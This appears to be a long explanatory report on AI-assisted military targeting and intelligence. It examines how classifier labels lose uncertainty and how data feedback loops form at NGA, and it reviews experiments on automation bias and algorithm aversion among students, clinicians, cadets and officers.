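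### From a score to a fact

A chain of command can also lose information without merging anything. March and Simon (1958), in *Organizations*, used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when people draw an inference from evidence and then pass on the inference instead of the evidence. The recipient can no longer check the reasoning, so she has to rely on her trust in the sender. Organisations cannot avoid this entirely, since no commander has time to look at 10,000 photographs. The danger is that doubts about the evidence can be lost without anyone deciding to remove them.

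Suppose a classifier gives a vehicle a score of 0.55 for "hostile", and the software labels every vehicle that scores above 0.5 as "hostile". Even if the scores are well calibrated, 45 of every 100 vehicles with that score are not hostile. The shared database shows only "hostile", as it would for a score of 0.99.

A later observation is four times as likely if the vehicle is not hostile as if it is. It should reduce a 0.55 probability that the vehicle is hostile to about 0.23, but a 0.99 probability only to about 0.96. A program that receives only the label has no way to determine which starting probability to use. If its developers wrote it to treat the label as certain, later observations will have no effect, because Bayes' rule leaves a probability of 1 unchanged.

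Several such labels in a row can make an improbable conclusion look likely. Suppose a vehicle is hostile with a probability of 0.55. If it is hostile, it belongs to a particular artillery battery with a probability of 0.8, and if so, the battery is preparing to fire with a probability of 0.7. All three probabilities exceed 0.5, so each judgement becomes a label. The full statement, "hostile vehicle, part of a battery that is preparing to fire", has a probability of only 0.31. AI agents that pass on their own inferences can lengthen such a chain without any person seeing the steps.

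Message formats limit what information can be passed on. According to *Electronics Material Officer*, a US Navy training text, the Link 11 data link passes tracks between computers with the identities friendly, hostile and unknown. The later Link 16 has more categories, including neutral and suspect, and a field for the specific type of object. A sender can express some doubt by choosing "suspect", but that is much coarser than a score.

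A track may also lose most of its properties once an operator moves it off its original data link, according to Wood, Garza and colleagues (2022) in *Common Message Sets Across Data Links*, a Naval Postgraduate School project. It may then lack the detail that forces need to use it.

### Old records

A record that was accurate when written can be wrong by the time someone else uses it. If a launcher has a 10 per cent chance of leaving its position each hour, the chance that it is still there after 12 hours is only 28 per cent, though its database entry looks the same.

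Good tracking software allows for this by increasing its stated error between observations. How fast the error should grow depends on what the object is. Li imagines an object that was in Shanghai an hour ago. An aeroplane could now be anywhere in east Asia, and is probably near Wuhan if it has been heading west. A hypersonic missile could have gone much further. A wrong label therefore also makes an old position misleading, because the software will search the wrong area.

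Corrections have to reach every copy of a judgement. Link 14, an older broadcast link that the Navy text also describes, can send "drop track" reports telling receiving ships that a track is no longer valid, but these reports do not reach copies in slides or spreadsheets. Even a written correction may go unread, as the analyst's 2019 note did before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

### When outputs become inputs

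Some systems influence the information they later receive. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, associate director for operations at NGA, described such an arrangement in June 2026 and called it a "virtuous data cycle". MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reports that computer vision first helps analysts choose which images to look at. The agency then structures the analysts' observations and feeds them back into its AI systems.

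Analysts can improve the software by correcting its mistakes, since each correction is a new training example. But they are unlikely to correct mistakes in images they never open. Suppose a district contains 100 launchers in the open and 100 under nets, and the software detects 90 of those in the open but only 30 of those under nets. If analysts confirm these detections and developers train the next version on them, only a quarter of the launchers in its examples will be under nets, compared with half of the real ones. The next version may be even worse at detecting launchers under nets if the training set treats the missed ones as background. Baker gave no figures on whether anything like this happens at NGA.

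Written reports can create a similar loop. Whitworth (2025), then director of NGA, said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that the agency was starting to train leading commercial models on its past reporting. If machine-made reports enter that collection unlabelled, a later model could learn an earlier model's mistakes as though people had checked them.

Decisions about where to look also create a feedback loop. Imagine two districts of equal size with 50 launchers each. Drones photograph 80 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second, and the classifier detects 90 per cent of the launchers in the photographs, which gives 36 in the first district and 9 in the second. If staff assign the next flights in proportion to these finds, they will send 80 per cent to the first district and 20 per cent to the second. Each week's finds will seem to confirm the plan,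 although both districts have the same number of launchers.

Staff can expose the mistake by dividing the number of finds by the area searched, which gives the same rate for both districts. To do this, they need a record of where the drones looked and found nothing, which a list of targets does not include. The closely watched district will also produce more false flags because the software examines more objects there.

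Detection tools already have a role in collection. Markham (2026), NGA's deputy director, told Congress in *National Security Space Programs* that the agency was working to integrate its Maven tools into military commands' workflows, partly to assist with collection. Commanders' requests and national priorities also affect where satellites look, and Markham did not say that detections alone determine this.

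### What human analysts have to state

US intelligence agencies have rules against several of these losses when people write the analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), applies to all of them. Analysts should identify their sources and describe what affects the sources' quality, including the age of the information and possible deception. They should also separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements, and assess plausible alternative explanations. When a major judgement differs from earlier published analysis, they should explain the change.

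On the directive's scale of likelihood, "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 per cent, "likely" means 55 to 80, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99. A score of 0.55 falls on the border between the first two, so an analyst who followed the scale could not report it simply as "hostile".

She would also have to keep her confidence separate from her estimate of likelihood. In the directive, likelihood refers to the event, while confidence refers to the basis for the judgement, such as the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not combine the two in one sentence. A classifier's score does not separate them. The classifier may return 0.55 both for a clear photograph of an ambiguous vehicle and for a blurred photograph of a type absent from its training data.

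A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, addresses the copying problem by requiring analysts to base their description of an intelligence source on the source document itself. If they change the description substantially, they must say so and explain why.

The National Intelligence University says agencies struggled to implement Directive 203 because it did not define levels of confidence, so analysts and agencies used the term inconsistently. The directive applies to "analytic products" and lets agencies adapt its standards to a product's purpose and timetable. It has no specific rule for a detection that moves from one program to another, and such a detection may never become part of a written product.

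### Labels on machine-made intelligence

NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" label fills part of this gap. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in June 2025 that software also generates the label, using information in the product. Whitworth said the products reached commanders, the secretary of defense and the president, who could use the label to judge the risk and ask further questions. He added that a person may still need to check the model's work in targeting, warning and navigation safety.

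The agency declined to publish the template or its full text, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes a score, the runner-up category or the age of the image. A reader told only that a machine made the product knows to be careful, but not which statements to doubt.

NGA also examines some models before their outputs spread. By May 2025 it had accredited two, including one used in NGA Maven, under a pilot programme with criteria for a "model card", a document describing the model. Accreditation can show how a model performed under test conditions, but a user still needs to know whether the image she is working with resembles those conditions.

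The amount of material is growing quickly. In 2025, Whitworth spoke of millions of detections a day. By March 2026, according to Markham, NGA Maven had more than 30,000 active users, up from 20,000 in May 2025, and automated tools did about 30 per cent of basic analytic work. In *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture* (2026), Whitworth's successor, Bredenkamp, told Congress that the volume of data entering the agency would more than triple by fiscal year 2032. She described computer vision as a way for analysts to sort images and share intelligence faster, and did not mention the label. A month later, Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026) reported her assurance that the agency would not abandon human analysts for machines.

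More of the agency's output may soon go directly to other programs. In July 2026 Steve Hall, NGA's deputy director of analysis, said he wanted his staff to replace long PDF reports with machine-readable intelligence for digital command and control systems. USGIF's *GEOINTeraction Tuesday* reports that he preferred ordinary automation to AI for delivery because it gives the same result every time. That would prevent random changes during delivery, but it would also pass on a wrong "hostile" label unchanged. A warning printed around a report will have no effect on the receiving program unless developers also send it as data and write the program to act on it.

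## Laboratory experiments on people working with imperfect automated aids

The district example used an invented figure for the share of wrong flags that an analyst misses. Laboratory experiments with planted errors have measured such shares.

### A simulated flight with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared 80 students who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computerised monitor. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. The eight trials lasted a little over an hour in total and contained 100 events.

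Half the participants had a monitor that announced events and recommended a response. It stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong directive on another six. The researchers warned this group that the monitor was not completely reliable, and said that the gauges and map were always accurate. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the experiment, gives the average results:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
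|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| 6 wrong directives | 3.92 followed (65%) | Does not apply |
| All 100 events | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

The errors of omission are the clearest evidence of bias, because both groups faced the same six events and only the group with the aid missed many of them. There is no such comparison for the errors of commission, but the correct information was on the same screen. Only one participant followed none of the wrong directives, and almost a quarter followed all six.

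Over all 100 events, people with the aid did better than those without it. Each of the 88 correct prompts raised the chance of a right response by about 13 percentage points. According to the published abstract, people without the aid outperformed those who had it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

The total gives every mistake equal weight, but mistakes in targeting are rarely equally serious. On these averages, the aid would have done more harm than good if following a wrong directive were at least 2.3 times as bad as missing an event. An army that considers attacking a farmer's tanker ten times as bad as missing a launcher should therefore not be reassured by the higher total.

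Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, although they said in a later questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a separate study, 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots who used paper checklists.

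### Two people watching one aid

Skitka tested whether a second person would catch what the first one missed, using 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring, and the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the unannounced events (31 per cent) and followed 3.25 of the wrong directives (54 per cent). Adding a second person did not significantly change either figure. If two people each missed 31 per cent of events independently, a pair would miss only about 10 per cent. The pair members' misses were therefore much closer to completely dependent than to independent, even though both people could see the gauges. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced errors of commission but not errors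 of omission.

### Information, analysis, choice and action

An aid can help at different points in a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, provide a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They distinguish four:

- Information acquisition: software chooses which of the day's drone images an analyst sees first.
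- Information analysis: it combines the evidence and labels the vehicle beside the barn "rocket launcher".
- Decision and action selection: it recommends an attack, or ranks the vehicle seventh on a list.
- Action implementation: it sends the approved order to the artillery.

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the third stage, for example, a program could offer several courses of action, recommend one, or carry one out unless somebody objects. These options leave the person with very different amounts of work.

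Two experiments compared errors at the second and third stages. Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or recommendation*, had participants identify aircraft with the help of status information, a recommendation or both. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task*, had participants decide which friendly unit should engage which target. In both experiments, wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information. A likely reason is that people who receive only a status report still have to work out what to do, and in doing so may notice that the report does not fit the other evidence.

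Labels can still be harmful. The participants could compare the aid's output with other information, but an officer who receives only the database entry "rocket launcher, hostile" has nothing to compare it with, so for her the label works much like a recommendation.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) examined the last stage in a simulation where the pilot also had tracking and monitoring tasks. In one condition, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. In another, the computer made that decision too. Participants responded faster to the monitoring task when they made the release decision themselves, and the paper recommends leaving it to the pilot. However, faster monitoring responses do not show that a pilot would notice a wrong identification.

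### Does more automation make failures worse?

If an aid does more of the work, people may do better while it functions and worse when it fails. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the main evidence for it, a meta-analysis that three of them published in 2014. The meta-analysis pooled the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

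The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the automation did and by how well people performed, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The average was 0.51 for routine performance, so more automation usually helped, but −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task themselves. Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will probably happen next, also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29).

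In the six experiments that compared support for analysis with support for choosing an action, the figures were more extreme, at 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. This suggests the risk is greatest when software starts to choose for people. However, few of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 figure is weak evidence.

A breakdown also differs from a wrong answer because officers know when they have lost their targeting software, but nothing on the screen shows them when it has mislabeled a tanker. In the meta-analysis, errors of omission and commission counted as signs of poor situation awareness. The link between more automation and poor situation awareness was weaker, and results varied between experiments.

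Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that those four show little sign of the effect. Their 2019 study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' situation awareness rose as the software took over more of a procedure, and their performance during failures did not get worse.

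Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, mainly because the failure was a stuck valve in the simulated plant rather than a fault in the software that helped the crews. It would be unsurprising if better software helped people deal with a stuck valve. They add that the study measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current readings, and that it may have had too few crews to detect a difference. The operators reported feeling more "out of the loop" as automation increased.

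The objection about the valve is convincing, but it does not refute the critics' main point. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they say the question is open.

Other results from professionals are mixed. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one, but that their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. An earlier experiment with controllers, listed by Jamieson and Skraaning, found no difference between degrees of automation on any measure. A bad aid can clearly impair experts too, but the size of that effect cannot be inferred from results with students.

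### Why people follow a wrong aid

The flight experiment does not fit well with the most obvious explanation, that people trust the aid too much. The monitor announced 94 per cent of events, but participants thought on average that it had announced only 81 per cent. It still misled them, even though they underestimated it. As with the pilots and the false fire warning, their actions did not match what they said about the aid.

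Attention better explains many errors of omission. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argue that people with several tasks move their attention away from whatever the automation seems to be handling, so they are looking elsewhere when it fails. Yet if the monitor in Skitka's experiment freed some of the students' attention, they did no better at the joystick task than students without it, and did not find the work any easier.

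People can also use an aid as a shortcut. Skitka told Aviation Today that people tend to ask why they should bother scanning and monitoring when the computer will get it right. She and her co-workers compare the aid to a colleague. People often make less effort in a group, feel less responsible for a shared task, and defer to someone they regard as an authority.

The questionnaires from the flight experiment give some support to this comparison. Participants who said the monitor let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The more often participants thought it gave wrong directives, the fewer of these errors they made. Participants answered after the trials, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves, and the correlations do not establish a cause.

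High past reliability makes the problem worse, because people gradually stop checking an aid that never gives them a reason to. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which some participants used an aid with constant reliability and others used one whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was much worse at detecting failures.

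Loss of situation awareness results partly from these other causes. An analyst who has stopped looking at the images no longer knows which vehicles moved overnight. When a label looks odd to her, she has to work out the current situation before she can judge the label, and she may not have time.

Checking also takes effort. Lyell and Coiera (2016), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies in health care and other fields and found automation bias even among people with only one task. They suggest that the bias depends on how hard the aid's output is to verify. This fits the result in *Counting the Bandages*, where the AI reviewer checked more when it expected more errors. But students still followed most of the wrong directives when checking took only a glance at a gauge, so easy checks are not enough, though they are probably necessary.

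These causes can produce the same mistake in three ways. A person may never look at the contradictory evidence, may look at it but trust the aid more, or may look at it without taking it in. Each case would need a different remedy. Making the raw image easier to open helps an analyst who would otherwise not look, but not one who sees a water tank and still accepts the aid's conflicting label.

### When people reject good advice

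Other experiments found people relying too little on automated aids. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and human ones, with money depending on accuracy. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than the model's.

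Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that ordinary participants gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But professionals in national security discounted the algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate, so experience can lead people to reject advice that would have helped them.

The two sets of results are more compatible than they appear. In the forecasting experiments, people saw the algorithm's mistakes and deliberately chose whether to use it. The students in the flight simulator were busy and had no such choice. A person may refuse an algorithm when asked whether she wants one, then rely on it heavily once it is on her screen and she has three other tasks to do.

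The air traffic controllers showed a milder form of rejection. Those who had worked with an imperfect aid felt more confident of managing without it than those who had worked with a reliable one, though the two groups' ratings of trust differed little. An officer who has seen her classifier mislabel a few vehicles might therefore ignore it, check it more carefully, or carry on as before, and asking her how much she trusts it may not reveal which.

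### People, machines and the two together

People are usually paired with machines to get better decisions than either would make alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. That shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and the results varied widely.

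People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A possible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI has failed. Combinations also did worse when people had to choose among given options, as they do in most target approvals, than when they had to create something, such as a text.

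The meta-analysis shows that adding a person does not guarantee greater accuracy, but this does not mean an army with an accurate classifier should remove its analysts. Average accuracy gives equal weight to a missed launcher and a mistaken attack, and an analyst who rejects many valid targets may still prevent the worst mistakes. The benchmark, the better of the person or the machine alone, is also demanding because staff often do not know in advance which will be better on the day's images.

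In one medical experiment, an AI aid was clearly worth using despite automation bias. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports the 2023 study, in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for torn ligaments. Their accuracy rose from 87.2 per cent alone to 96.4 per cent with AI. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors, or fewer than 2 scans in 100, to automation bias.

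In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. The study had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all levels of experience classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to about 20 per cent for inexperienced radiologists and about 45 per cent for very experienced ones.

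Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) give a much smaller figure in *Automation bias*, a review of 74 studies mainly from health care. In the few studies whose results they could combine, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. The estimates differ partly because the studies make different comparisons. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong advice with right advice, so their gap includes both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice. A comparison with no advice, as in the flight experiment, isolates the harm.

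### Advice from language models

Unlike the flight monitor, a language model can explain its advice in fluent prose. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed participants a model's answers and asked how likely each was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the longer answers were no more accurate. An intelligence officer could likewise place too much trust in a detailed paragraph about why a vehicle is a launcher.

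Training does not seem to prevent the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases, with advice from a language model, to 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The second group benefited from good advice, so the difference again overstates the harm compared with having no model.

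In Shi and colleagues' observational comparison, groups with AI assistance were also less accurate than unaided people on the items the model had got wrong. Together, these experiments give good reason to think the older findings still apply. People given wrong advice by a language model do worse, experience and warnings protect them only partly, and a good overall score can hide the problem. Better models may change how often wrong advice occurs more than how people respond to it. A model that is right 99 times in 100 gives its users fewer occasions to go wrong, but also less practice in noticing errors. None of these studies followed users for long enough to show which effect is larger.

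### From the laboratory to the command post

The students in the flight experiment knew that their gauges never failed and that the monitor might, so the correct response to any conflict was obvious. In a headquarters, the analyst's photograph may be blurred, the radar report may be old, and the enemy may have built a decoy, so she will sometimes be right to believe the classifier over her own eyes. Such conflicts are probably harder to resolve than those in the laboratory, and it is also harder to say afterwards who was biased.

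The consequences of a mistake also differ. An officer who approves a wrong target may kill people and face an inquiry, which could make her more careful than a student in an experiment. The risk of an inquiry could also make her reluctant to overrule the machine, if she expects more blame for ignoring a correct warning than for following a false one. Short experiments without rank, orders or careers cannot show which effect is stronger.

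The results also do not show what happens when people work together for months. The students had two five-minute practice trials before the experiment began. Over a longer period, analysts may learn that a classifier confuses tankers with launchers at dusk, and tell the next shift. Or they may stop opening the images after a long run of correct labels.

The largest gap concerns rare errors. The flight monitor failed on 12 events in 100, because researchers need enough failures to count. If a targeting system made one mistake in 1,000 labels, a team would have to process 50,000 labels to encounter 50 mistakes. At 1,000 labels a shift, that would take 50 shifts, and somebody would have to know the correct label in every case to tell which mistakes the team had missed.

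## Experiments and surveys with soldiers and officers

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students, pilots or medical staff. Only a few researchers have tested soldiers, officers or cadets. Some measured whether participants changed their answers, some whether they approved strikes, and others how much they said they trusted the machine. Several of these researchers conclude that military people are more likely to resist a machine's advice than to accept it blindly.

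### Identifying aircraft with advice

The most direct test surveyed civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or fully hidden.

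After most answers, participants received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation.

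Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to overestimate it, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. To test this, they gave each person an AI background score from 0 to 1 that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent at the lowest score, peaked at 25 per cent and fell to 16 per cent at the highest.

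The evidence for the final fall is thin. Three quarters of the scores were below about 0.31, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions on AI correctly. The published coefficients also imply that the 16 per cent figure is the model's prediction for a perfect score of 1. The highest actual score was about 0.9, for which the same coefficients give about 19 per cent.

The curve also counts every changed answer, whether or not the change was a mistake, so someone who corrects a wrong answer after good advice adds as much to it as someone whom the aid misled. A figure in the appendix is more informative because it shows the share of changes that were for the better. Among people who had identified fewer than three of the five practice aircraft correctly, that share rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. This supports the idea that knowledge helps people tell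 good advice from bad, at least among those who struggle with the task.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against visible features of the aircraft.

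| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same, as a share of easy rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first pair of error rates covers all rounds, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. The second pair covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, so it better measures how often a wrong recommendation misleads someone. These rates are roughly twice as high because the AI was wrong in about half the rounds. They come from a model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and views of AI.

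Even the higher rates understate how persuasive the AI was. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, which excluded anyone who had already chosen the wrong answer before receiving wrong advice. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, wrong advice overturned about 11 per cent of the cadets' correct answers and 35 per cent of the public's. These are rough estimates, since the real rounds were harder, but they suggest that the cadets' advantage over the public was larger than the published rates show.

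The figures for algorithm aversion are much less useful. Kahn and colleagues describe them as rejections of correct advice, and conclude that both groups were far more prone to aversion than to automation bias. But the advice was correct in only about half of the 516 cadet rounds, or roughly 258, and they count 229 rejections. Cadets who were right 77 per cent of the time in practice are very unlikely to have wrongly rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count apparently includes everyone who kept their answer when the AI was right, even those who already agreed with it, such as a cadet who says "enemy", learns that the AI also says "enemy" and keeps her answer.

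Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the system. But a participant who keeps an answer that the system agrees with has not rejected its advice, so a measure of aversion would need to count only the rounds in which correct advice contradicted the participant's first answer. The 45 per cent figure does not show how often cadets reject good advice, or whether they do so more or less than the public.

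### Does training explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it. West Point introduces all cadets to AI, and the cadets scored higher than the public on every measure of AI background. They were also more cautious. Members of the public who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

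A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. With only two possible answers, the public's score of 52 per cent when practising was barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that the researchers describe as extensively tested. That person may make more errors than a cadet even if they rely on the AI no more than the available information justifies.

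Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the difference between the groups remained. However, five practice rounds without time pressure give only a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the effect of skill. Their model also does not directly support the training explanation, because AI background did not predict errors once they controlled for group membership.

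The public sample also differed from the cadets in that it was surveyed in 2022, three years earlier, and came from nine countries. Women made up 57 per cent of the public sample and 28 per cent of the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the task, but by 2025 the cadets had had much more opportunity to see AI systems make mistakes, with or without Army instruction. West Point also selects its students, and fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey.

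The best sign of calibration is that the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6 per cent). The public's rates barely differed between the two descriptions (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Taking account of test results is a useful habit for an officer, but it protects her only if the description is accurate. In this experiment it was not, because the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random for both kinds of adviser.

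The design also left out errors of omission. Participants always had to give an answer, and they could revise it only after receiving a recommendation, so nobody could miss an aircraft because the AI gave no recommendation. Students in the flight experiment made many such errors, and the West Point results do not show whether cadets would make fewer.

To find out whether training helps, researchers could randomly assign cadets to take an AI course before or after the test. If those who took the course first followed wrong advice less often, without rejecting good advice more often, this would suggest that the training probably helped.

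### A replica of an Israeli targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. For both, the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

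In the main comparison described by Shereshevsky (2026) in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. More detailed information eliminated the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

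Soldiers approved fewer strikes when the system supplied the information, and the difference was greatest where a mistake could kill the most civilians. Shereshevsky writes that legal and ethical scholars often expect people to defer to AI recommendations until they approve them without exercising judgement, frequently without empirical evidence for this expectation. The result seriously challenges that expectation, because soldiers who automatically deferred to machines should have approved at least as many strikes when the system supplied the information.

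However, officers who prefer human intelligence can still rely too much on machines. For example, they might approve 90 per cent of nominations from people and 85 per cent of those from software. If only 60 per cent of the software's nominations are valid, they approve far too many of them, even though they trust the software less. Their preference is justified, rather than a sign of algorithm aversion, if the human intelligence is more accurate.

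More approvals do not necessarily mean better judgement. Suppose software nominates 100 targets, of which 80 are valid, and officers approve 60 valid targets and 10 invalid ones. After the developers add an explanation to each nomination, the officers might approve 72 valid targets and 12 invalid ones. The explanations would have made the officers more willing to attack, but one approval in seven would be wrong, as before. If they instead approved 75 valid targets and 5 invalid ones, approvals would rise by less but judgement would have improved.

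The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports a change of the second kind, in which explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluation. More thought may well help, particularly if the added details give an officer something to check. But in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments with language models, longer explanations raised people's confidence without making the answers more accurate. A convincing test of explanations in targeting would plant errors among the nominations and count how many of those errors officers reject.

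### What US officers say they trust

Other studies measure officers' attitudes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. These students are senior officers, the group from which the United States draws its generals and admirals. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lushenko reports that nearly 100 gave usable answers and that they are not a representative sample.

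Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge a series of cases whose features vary at random, so that a researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that US forces use in a large war against an equally strong enemy. The descriptions varied in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilian casualties and the number of soldiers it saved. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to run from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

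Civilian casualties had the largest effect on trust, which was 0.31 lower at the highest casualty level than at the lowest (0 to 2 casualties). Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for technology that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous technology, and it fell further when full autonomy was combined with strikes. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether a rival such as China had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

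These officers seem to have been mildly trusting on the whole, with strong conditions, although Lushenko presents them as sceptics. On his scale, 0.5 is neutral, and trust in most versions was around 0.65. Of the average ratings he reports, only the one for the highest level of civilian casualties, 0.47, fell below neutral.

Each description also told the officers how precise the technology was and how many civilians it harmed, which nobody knows during a real decision. An officer who reads "rocket launcher, 0.81" does not know whether the label is right or how many civilians an attack will harm. The experiment shows what kind of technology officers would like to have, but not whether they would notice when it goes wrong. It also does not test advice to senior leaders very directly. Lushenko's journal article applies the results to strategic decisions, while his article for the Modern War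 Institute applies them to the battlefield. He argues that the same attitudes probably hold at both levels, and invites other researchers to test this.

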